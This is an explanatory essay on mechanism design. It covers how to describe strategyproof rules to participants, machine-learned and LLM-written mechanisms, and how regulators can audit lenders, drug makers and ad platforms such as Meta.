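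- Use everyone else's lists to work out which schools the student could get. This is her menu.
- Give her the school on the menu that she ranked highest.

A student cannot change her menu of schools, because the clerk works it out without her list. If she lists her true preferences, she gets the school she likes most on that menu. These two facts are enough to prove that the mechanism is strategyproof.

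The clerk finds a student's menu under deferred acceptance by leaving her out and running the procedure with the schools making the offers. Her menu contains every school that has an empty seat or ranks her above the student it admitted. Take Dana, who wanted Birch, then Ash, then Cedar. Without her, Farah goes to Ash, Eli goes to Birch and Cedar is empty. Ash ranks Dana above Farah, but Birch ranks her below Eli. Her menu is therefore Ash and Cedar, and she gets Ash, as she did under the usual procedure. She would also have got Ash if she had listed it first, and no list could have got her into Birch.

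Because each student chooses from her own menu, this description does not make clear why two students never end up with the same seat, as the usual one does. For top trading cycles, Gonczarowski and colleagues can show both the student's menu and why no two students get the same seat by having the clerk carry out all the trades that do not involve the student before she chooses. They prove that no small change to the usual description of deferred acceptance can do the same. The clerk would need records that grow with the square of the number of students, so 1,000 students would require roughly a million entries instead of 1,000.

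In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) tested descriptions of the deferred acceptance rule on 542 people, some at Cornell University and some online. Each person learned about the rule in one of five ways, ranked four cash prizes in ten rounds against computer players, and answered 18 questions about whether it is best to rank honestly.

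| What participants learned | Average score on the questions | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 54% | 48% |
| The usual procedure, in full | 56% | 56% |
| The menu procedure, in full | 58% | 50% |
| A textbook definition of strategyproofness, in plain words | 62% | 53% |
| Only that they get their top choice from a menu they cannot affect | 71% | 59% |

After training in the usual procedure, 76% of participants could calculate an assignment without a mistake on their first attempt, but the training taught participants almost nothing about strategy. The full menu procedure did no better, perhaps because the calculation obscured the point. The short statement about the menu worked best, but even then people ranked the prizes honestly only 59% of the time.

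Most participants who scored above roughly 75% to 80% on the questions ranked honestly in 80% to 100% of rounds, while those with low or middling scores did so in about half. An explanation that people only partly understand may therefore do little to encourage honesty. The comparison does not prove that understanding causes honesty, since people who do well on such questions may differ in other ways. None of the five versions advised people to be honest, so the experiment also did not test how well the short statement would work alongside such advice.

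Unlike the full procedure, the short statement has to be taken on trust. People have some reason to be wary. Li cites research on Google's advertising auction, which the company's materials appeared to present as strategyproof when it was not. A school district could put the short statement on the first page of its guide and the full procedure at the back, for parents or journalists who want to check it.

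### Justifying the result to those who lost

Even people who understand a rule may resent its result. An explanation can tell a refused borrower what to change before trying again, such as paying off debts. This kind of explanation doesn't help an employee whose colleagues chose a different AI assistant, because the employee cannot change the colleagues' preferences. Alape Suryanarayana and colleagues argue that the explanation should instead show why the result is reasonable for the group. It can appeal to a principle, such as envy-freeness, or to the person's own stake in the result.

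Citing a principle alone may not persuade people. In a version of one of their examples, three housemates share a rent of 3,000, and each values a different room at 3,000 and the other two at nothing. Suppose each gets the room she values, but one of them pays the whole rent. Nobody envies anyone, because the one who pays has no use for the free rooms. She would still be right to complain, because an equal split is also envy-free and leaves each of them 2,000 better off than with no room. The useful explanation compares the chosen division with another that she might have had in mind.

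Experiments on voting had similar results. The survey describes a study in which Alape Suryanarayana and other researchers gave people explanations of ranked-choice elections. Explanations that compared the winner with the participant's favourite raised satisfaction and acceptance most when the winner was the participant's least favourite option. In another study, of software that settles disputes over shared photos and posts, people also preferred such comparisons when the recommendation went against their wishes. The survey does not give the size of these effects, so an operator cannot use it to estimate how many people on the losing side would accept a result because of an explanation.

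Users of Spliddit, a website that divides rent and other shared costs, judged a division unfair when they saw only their own result, and fair when they also saw everyone's preferences and results. Showing this information is a problem when preferences are private, so one team slightly altered the valuations before showing them to the housemates.

Satisfaction is a doubtful test of an explanation, however, because a true justification can support a questionable result. In the earlier vote among seven employees, X won with three first choices, against two each for Y and Z. An operator could truthfully tell Z's supporters that X had more first choices than Z. But four of the seven preferred Y to X, and five preferred Y to Z, so Y would have won a direct vote against either. An operator can avoid choosing a principle to fit the result by announcing it before the vote.

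### Mechanisms that a computer designs

People designed all the rules described so far and could at least explain them to one another, but researchers now also train neural networks to design mechanisms. Roger Myerson showed in 1981 how to find the auction that earns a seller the most from a single item. When a seller has several items, economists know the best auction only in special cases, but a neural network can search numerically for a good one.

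In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2019), Paul Dütting and colleagues trained a network that takes in all the bids and calculates who wins what and who pays how much. Training raises the seller's average revenue while penalising what they call regret:

Regret = the most a bidder could gain by lying, with the other bids fixed

A strategyproof auction has zero regret for every bidder and every set of bids. In the painting auction, if all three bid their true values and the winner paid her own bid, Ana's regret would be almost 3, because a bid just above 7 would still have won. The network's average regret was very small, and its revenue was close to the maximum in cases where economists knew what the maximum was.

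A small average gain from lying is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness. A few bidders may be able to gain much more than the average, and the computer's search for profitable lies may miss the best one. A bidder can't tell whether lying would help her by reading the rule, because it consists of thousands of numerical weights. She also can't use any of the one-sentence arguments that show why truthful bidding is safe in a second-price auction.

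Menus can avoid this problem. For a single buyer, Dütting and colleagues also trained a network that produces a list of bundles and prices, from which the buyer takes whichever is best for her. She can't gain by lying about her values, however the computer arrived at the list. *GemNet* (2024), by Tonghan Wang, Yanchen Jiang and David Parkes, extends this to several bidders by calculating each bidder's menu from the others' bids. As with menus in school choice, two people might choose the same item, so the method adjusts the prices after training to prevent this. Bidders can then know that honesty is safe without knowing why their menu has those prices.

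Another approach is to have the computer write a rule that people can read. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) treats mechanism design as a programming task. A language model writes candidate rules as short programs, the system scores them, and the model revises the better ones. A separate step repairs any rule that violates a requirement such as strategyproofness. The repair usually reduces performance somewhat. An economist can inspect and test the resulting code, which is an advance on a table of weights. Participants may still not understand it, since explaining the full procedure of deferred acceptance taught people little about whether honesty was in their interest.

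#### A rule trained to win votes

Computers can also learn what people consider fair. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues had groups of four play an investment game online. One player usually started with more coins than the others. Each decided how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule then shared it out. Suppose the rich player puts in 3 of 10 coins, two poorer players put in both of their 2 coins, and the last keeps both. The fund is 7 × 1.6 = 11.2, and three familiar rules divide it like this:

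| Rule | Rich player | Each poorer contributor | Player who kept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| In proportion to coins put in | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0 |

The researchers trained one network to imitate how people played and voted, and another to find a rule that these simulated voters would prefer. Real players then played under both the learned rule and a human-designed alternative, and a majority voted for the learned one. The learned rule resembled the last rule in the table, but gave almost nothing back to players who put in less than about half of what they had.

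This summary shows that a learned rule can be explained, though the summary only approximates the network. The vote is also weaker evidence of fairness than it may seem, because when three players out of four are poorer, training a rule to win votes pushes it towards their interests. Players judged the rules after trying them for small sums, and they might want more explanation if a tax authority used one.

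### A simple rule or a better-performing one

A designer may have to choose between a rule that people understand and a more complicated one with better predicted results. Those predictions usually assume that everyone plays well. Suppose the complicated rule is worth 110 if people are honest and the simple one 100, and each round that goes wrong reduces the value by 40. With the error rates from Li's prize experiment, 36% and 7%, the complicated rule is worth 110 − 0.36 × 40 = 95.6 on average and the simple one 100 − 0.07 × 40 = 97.2. The complicated rule is better only if a mistake reduces the value by less than about 34.

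Simplicity has other benefits that such a calculation leaves out. People may be more willing to take part in a mechanism they understand, and Li notes that a simple auction with more bidders can earn more than an ideal one with fewer. Participants and journalists can also notice when a simple mechanism has gone wrong.

But choosing a simple mechanism can reduce welfare. Li cites a proof that, when several substitutable items are sold to bidders with independent values, some obviously strategyproof mechanism always achieves at least half of the best possible average welfare. Half is the worst case, but a hospital system could not accept a loss close to that. *Are simple mechanisms optimal when agents are unsophisticated?* shows that a designer who abandons simplicity can no longer predict how people will play, but may still get a better result however they resolve their confusion.

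Whether to use an efficient rule that participants can't easily understand depends heavily on their expertise. The case for such a rule is strong when telecoms companies bid for radio spectrum, because they can hire economists and an outside auditor can check the result. Parents choose a school only once or twice in their lives, often without advice, and those who misunderstand the rule may lose a place for years. In school choice, the designer should give up a rule that parents can follow only if the alternative has a large and well-tested advantage.

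A pilot can measure that advantage with real participants instead of simulated honest ones, and show which groups make the mistakes. Even if nobody adopts the complicated rule, it gives the designer a benchmark for the simple one. If a trained network earns only 2% more than a second-price auction, the seller can keep the simpler auction and know how much revenue they give up.

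## Holding the operator to the design

The methods so far assume that whoever runs the system wants it to work as designed. But a lender may want to keep out a group it dislikes, and an advertising platform may earn more by breaking its own auction rules. A regulator who wants to stop them is in the same position as a lender facing strategic applicants, because the firm knows its data and its model and the regulator does not. In economists' terms, the regulator is the principal and the firm is the agent.

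### What a planner who values equity would change

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, divide a learning system into two parts. The predictive algorithm turns past data into predictions, and the decision rule turns predictions into decisions. They begin with a planner who runs the system herself, has a limited number of places, and gives extra welfare weight to a disadvantaged group. She ranks people by

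Welfare weight × predicted outcome

and admits them in that order until the places run out. Suppose she is hiring, the weights are 1.2 for the disadvantaged group and 1 for everyone else, and the last place goes to someone with a weighted score of 60. An applicant from the advantaged group then needs a predicted output of 60, and one from the disadvantaged group needs 60 ÷ 1.2 = 50.

The weights change these cut-offs but, as Rambachan and colleagues prove, give the planner no reason to train the predictive algorithm differently. She still wants the most accurate predictions she can get, from an algorithm that uses every informative feature, including group membership. This holds even if the data are biased. Suppose managers' reviews rate women 5 points too low. A planner who knows this can train on the reviews and add 5 points to each woman's prediction. She could not make this correction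 if she had deleted sex from the data. She should ignore the reviews only if she believes they contain no information about how well people work.

The planner also does not need a parity constraint in training, because she can set a separate cut-off for each group. This argument does not apply where the law forbids separate cut-offs.

### What an audit makes possible

Now suppose private employers do the hiring, and some of them are prejudiced in the way Becker described. The regulator does not know which employers are prejudiced or which features predict good work in each job. Her only power is to tell employers which features they may use.

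In this example, a certificate predicts output but club membership does not, and few people in the disadvantaged group belong to the club. Half of certificate holders are club members. A prejudiced employer counts the disadvantaged group's output at half its true value.

| Applicants | Output per worker | Share from the disadvantaged group | Value to the prejudiced employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, club member | 10 | 10% | 9.5 |
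| Certificate, not a member | 10 | 70% | 6.5 |
| No certificate | 6 | 60% | 4.2 |

If the regulator bans the use of group membership but allows the other two features, the employer hires club members first. If she allows only the certificate, the employer values people with one at an average of 8 and people without one at 4.2, so it ranks them in the same order as an unprejudiced employer would.

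The regulator does not know that the club is irrelevant, and in another job it might be a good predictor. Each extra feature she allows makes honest employers more accurate and gives prejudiced ones another way to screen people out. Rambachan and colleagues prove that some discrimination therefore survives even under the best regulation, as long as prejudice changes how employers rank applicants.

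When an employer uses a learned rule, the regulator can also inspect the training data and training procedure. She can then see that the certificate predicts output and the club does not, and allow the employer to use only the certificate. In the model, this reduces discrimination to zero. But if the employer discloses only its decision rule, she sees that it favours club members but not why, and is no better off than before. Publishing a rule may help the people it applies to without giving a regulator enough information to supervise the firm.

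The result relies on strong assumptions. Group membership must add no information once the relevant features are known, and the audit must reveal the true relationship between features and outcomes, which it may not do if the dataset is small or selective. The regulator and the firm must also agree on what to predict. Rambachan and colleagues cite a hospital tool that predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their health and produced large racial disparities. An auditor who checked only whether each feature helped predict cost would have found nothing wrong.

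### Regulating a model that is too complicated to read

A regulator may be unable to make sense of a credit model with hundreds of features even if she has a copy. One response is to allow only simple models. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, compare this with letting the lender use a complicated model and regulating a short summary of it. The summary is a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few variables. The regulator dictates the weights in the summary, and the lender chooses the rest:

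Prediction = part that the summary covers + remainder

A simple model leaves no remainder, so the regulator controls everything, but the model ignores a lot of useful information. Blattner and colleagues prove that the summary works better when the difference between what the regulator and the lender want is easier to summarise than the regulator's own ideal model.

The choice of variables in the summary also matters. Suppose a company suspects that a hiring manager's scoring model disadvantages women. A university degree may explain most of the variation in scores, while career gaps are more closely linked to sex. Most general-purpose explanation tools are designed to describe as much of the model's behaviour as possible, so they would report the effect of the degree. A targeted summary reports the effect of career gaps, because the company and the manager are likely to disagree about it.

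Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 American credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's model could use 518 variables, and each summary used five. They assumed the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%. The gaps below are between minority applicants and the rest, in percentage points.

| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average predicted repayment | Average squared error |
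|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no regulation | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, five variables | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

Requiring a simple model raised the lender's error by 18% and still left a larger approval gap than either summary did. With the targeted summary, the error rose by 10% and the approval gap almost disappeared. Letting the regulator choose the simple model's weights would have reduced that model's gap to 1.00 point, but its error would have been 0.1142.

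The 0.04 applies only to a cut-off of 85%. The gap in predicted repayment was still 4 points, so a lender that used the same scores to set interest rates could charge minority borrowers more on average. By that measure, the targeted summary was only slightly better than the general one. The data leave out people whom lenders had refused, and the researchers had to infer race and ethnicity from names and addresses.

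A similar test concerned a regulator worried about recessions. The targeted summary reduced the model's error in a simulated downturn from 0.178 to 0.156, compared with 0.175 for the regulator's preferred simple model. But in good times, it raised the lender's error from 0.093 to 0.125.

In the test on minority applicants, the lender cared only about accuracy. A lender that wanted to discriminate could do so through whatever the summary does not cover. A targeted summary is therefore a reasonable check on a lender that is indifferent to the gap, but a regulator who suspects deliberate discrimination needs the fuller audit that Rambachan and colleagues describe.

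### Rules that the operator cannot gain by breaking

Some mechanisms give the operator little reason to cheat, but the seller in a sealed second-price auction can gain by lying about the bids. When Ana bids 10 for the painting, Ben 7 and Chloe 4, Ana should pay 7. But only the seller sees all the bids. If she tells Ana that the second-highest bid was 9.90, Ana pays 9.90 and cannot detect the lie. Bidders who expect this have a reason to bid less than their true values.

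Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call a mechanism credible if the operator cannot gain by breaking the rules in a way that no participant could detect. *Multi-item Non-truthful Auctions Achieve Good Revenue* (2020) explains that the operator can break the rules undetected when what each bidder sees has an innocent explanation.

A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays her own bid, so the seller cannot raise the price by lying about other bids. An ascending auction can be credible too. After Ben drops out at 7, the seller could pretend that someone else is still bidding, but she does not know Ana's limit and might lose the sale. Suppose the seller thinks Ana's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12. Ana is still in at 7, so the chance that she would pay 8 is 0.8. Faking bids up to 8 would earn the seller 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 on average, less than the 7 she can have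 for certain. Faking bids would earn her more only if the price were below 6, and she can rule that out by announcing a minimum price of 6 in advance, which is also the minimum price that earns her the most.

According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), Akbarpour and Li proved that no single-round sealed-bid auction can be at once credible, strategyproof and as profitable as possible for the seller. The first-price auction is not strategyproof, and the ascending auction takes more than one round. Later designs use cryptography to get around this limit. Bidders publish their bids in a form nobody can read until bidding closes, so the seller can't invent a bid after seeing the others. These designs have all three properties only for certain patterns of bidders' values.

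*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) shows that a seller with private information can gain by quietly lowering the minimum price for the last bidder she approaches. It also shows that no change to how she hides her information removes this incentive without reducing her revenue.

An advertising platform has more ways to cheat than the painting's seller, because it calculates how relevant each advert is to each user, and advertisers can't check the calculation. A school district could give a place to an official's child and tell the displaced student that someone with higher priority had taken it. However, credibility concerns only what one participant could notice alone. If the operator must keep a record of every bid or ranking, an auditor can catch both kinds of cheating by comparing the record with what participants say they submitted.

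### A menu that keeps bad products out

Regulators also have to decide which products firms may sell. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows that a fixed standard of evidence can attract bad products. Suppose a drug company pays $10 million for a trial that a useless drug passes 5% of the time and an effective one 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to make 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −$5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to make $40 million, so it does. If companies tested 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless.

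The regulator could set a stricter standard for larger markets, but often only the company knows how large its market is. Bates and colleagues therefore propose a statistical contract. The company chooses a test from a menu, pays for it, and receives a licence that limits its profit according to the result.

Jordan suggests using such contracts for self-driving vehicles. In the following example, amounts are in millions of dollars, and every test costs the company 10. A safe vehicle passes the easy test 95% of the time, the standard test 80% and the strict test 56%. The last three columns give a safe vehicle's average earnings in markets of different sizes, before subtracting the cost of the test.

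| Test | Chance that an unsafe vehicle passes | Limit on earnings | Unsafe vehicle's average earnings, at most | Safe, market of 50 | Safe, market of 200 | Safe, market of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 50 | 10 | **47.5** | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Standard | 5% | 200 | 10 | 40 | **160** | 160 |
| Strict | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 28 | 112 | **560** |

A company with an unsafe vehicle can at best break even, and slightly lower limits would make it lose money. A company with a safe vehicle gains by entering, and the larger its market, the stricter the test it chooses. The regulator doesn't need to know the vehicle's quality or the market's size to get this result.

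The condition that every item on the menu must meet is

Average licence for a bad product ≤ cost of the test

Dividing the licence's value by the cost of the test gives an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the product is bad. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) explains that the same average determines both how strong the evidence is and whether it pays to enter. For example, a bad product has at most a 5% chance of an e-value of 20 or more, and so of a licence worth at least 20 times the cost of the test.

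Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator who does not know how many bad products are awaiting approval gets the best worst-case result exactly when the menu meets this condition. If the public benefit of good products rises in proportion to their profits, she should offer every licence that meets the condition. She doesn't have to list them, because each company can propose its own and she only has to check the average.

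Bates and colleagues examined simplified versions of American drug approval to see whether existing rules already keep bad products out. They assumed that the trials cost $50 million in total. The table shows a company's expected profit, in millions of dollars, from testing a drug it knows is useless.

| Evidence required | Approval worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
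| Two successful trials | −49 | −44 | 13 |
| One trial with a stronger result | −45 | 0 | 450 |
| One success in two trials | −1 | 444 | 4,900 |

The usual requirement of two successful trials deters useless drugs except in the largest markets, but the loosest standard does not. These figures leave out lawsuits, reputational damage, and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs, all of which make cheating less attractive. They also assume the company knows its drug is useless, which is seldom certain.

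The American drug regulator does not limit profits, so a full statistical contract would need new legal powers. The contract would also need to change for learning systems, because a firm can retrain its model the day after it passes a test. The licence could lapse whenever the model changes substantially. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the framework to adaptive experiments.

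### Why auditors must examine the whole advertising system

In the earlier advertising example, only men saw a job advert because other companies bid more to reach women. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues found this effect on Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). They had no access to Facebook's systems, so they spent over $8,500 on their own adverts and recorded who saw them.

In one experiment, identical adverts ran for the same target audience with different budgets, to isolate the effect of the market. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw the advert when the budget was very low, but less than 45% when it was high. An employer with a small budget can therefore reach proportionally fewer women without intending to.

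They then changed the content and kept the target audience the same. The audience could be over 80% male for bodybuilding adverts and over 90% female for cosmetics adverts. To test whether users' clicks caused this, the researchers made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but Facebook still delivered the adverts differently. This suggests that software had classified the images and predicted who would be interested before users reacted.

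The same thing happened with real jobs. The researchers chose the same target audience for adverts for lumber, supermarket cashier and taxi jobs, but in the most extreme cases the lumber adverts reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, the cashier adverts one that was 85% female, and the taxi adverts one that was 75% Black. Some of their housing adverts reached an audience that was over 72% Black, and others one that was about 51% Black. Ali and colleagues point out that these figures describe their own adverts, not job or housing adverts in general.

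An auditor needs to measure who sees the adverts as well as check the auction rules and the predictions, because who sees them depends on the advertisers' choices, the predictions, the rival bids and how the platform spreads each budget over time.

### What Meta agreed to do

In June 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, settled a case about housing adverts with the US government. According to the Justice Department, this was its first case challenging algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, and the first time that a court would oversee how Meta targets and delivers adverts. For housing adverts, Meta agreed to:

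- stop using its "Special Ad Audience" tool, which the department said relied on a discriminatory algorithm
- offer advertisers no targeting options that directly describe or relate to characteristics protected by the Act
- build a system to reduce the disparities that its own delivery algorithms cause.

Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, which the Justice Department describes as the maximum under the Act at the time. That sum could hardly deter a company with annual revenue of more than $100 billion, so the settlement's practical force came from the court order.

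Meta called the new system the Variance Reduction System. Variance here means the difference in make-up between the audience eligible to see an advert and the audience that sees it. In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets for reducing this variance. Marketing Dive reported that they had chosen an outside firm, Guidehouse, to check compliance, and that the court would settle any disputes.

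*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system with real adverts. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The researchers also found three weaknesses in the settlement's terms.

The targets count how often Meta shows an advert, not how many people see it. If Meta shows an advert 400 times to each of two groups, the counts are equal even if it reaches 400 people in one group and shows it four times each to 100 people in the other. Meta can also meet the targets by levelling down. If an advert reaches 300 people in one group and 200 in another of the same size, cutting both to 180 removes the disparity but leaves both groups with less access to housing adverts. The terms also let Meta apply the system only to small advertisers.

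The researchers designed an alternative that showed adverts to more people in every group and cost advertisers less than Meta's system did. The higher cost therefore came from Meta's design, and fairness did not require it.

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to a letter from the Justice Department to the judge. That date has passed, so the settlement no longer requires Meta to meet the targets unless the parties or the court extended it. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but the government would have to bring a new case to get another order of this kind.

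### Can incentives replace public control?

One objection to this approach is that it treats a political problem as a technical one. Even when a regulator designs contracts well, companies still decide what to build, and, as Abebe and Kasy argue, much depends on who has the power to choose an algorithm's objective. Companies can also lobby for weak targets or hire away the people who understand their models.

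The evidence supports much of this objection. Meta changed its system because the government sued it under a civil-rights law. The economic models also assume public authority. In the model by Rambachan and colleagues, someone must be able to demand a firm's training data, and in the one by Bates and colleagues, someone must be able to limit its profits. Neither model covers how a government acquires these powers, or what to do when the public disagrees about the goal.

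But public authority does not remove the incentive problem. The government had a court order, an outside reviewer and agreed targets, yet Meta could still meet the targets in ways that did little for people looking for a home. Incentive theory helps the officials who draft such terms by leading them to ask, before they sign, how a company could comply with the least effort. For housing adverts, they could count the people who see an advert instead of the number of times it is shown, forbid any fall in the number of people reached in each group, and cover large advertisers as well as small ones.
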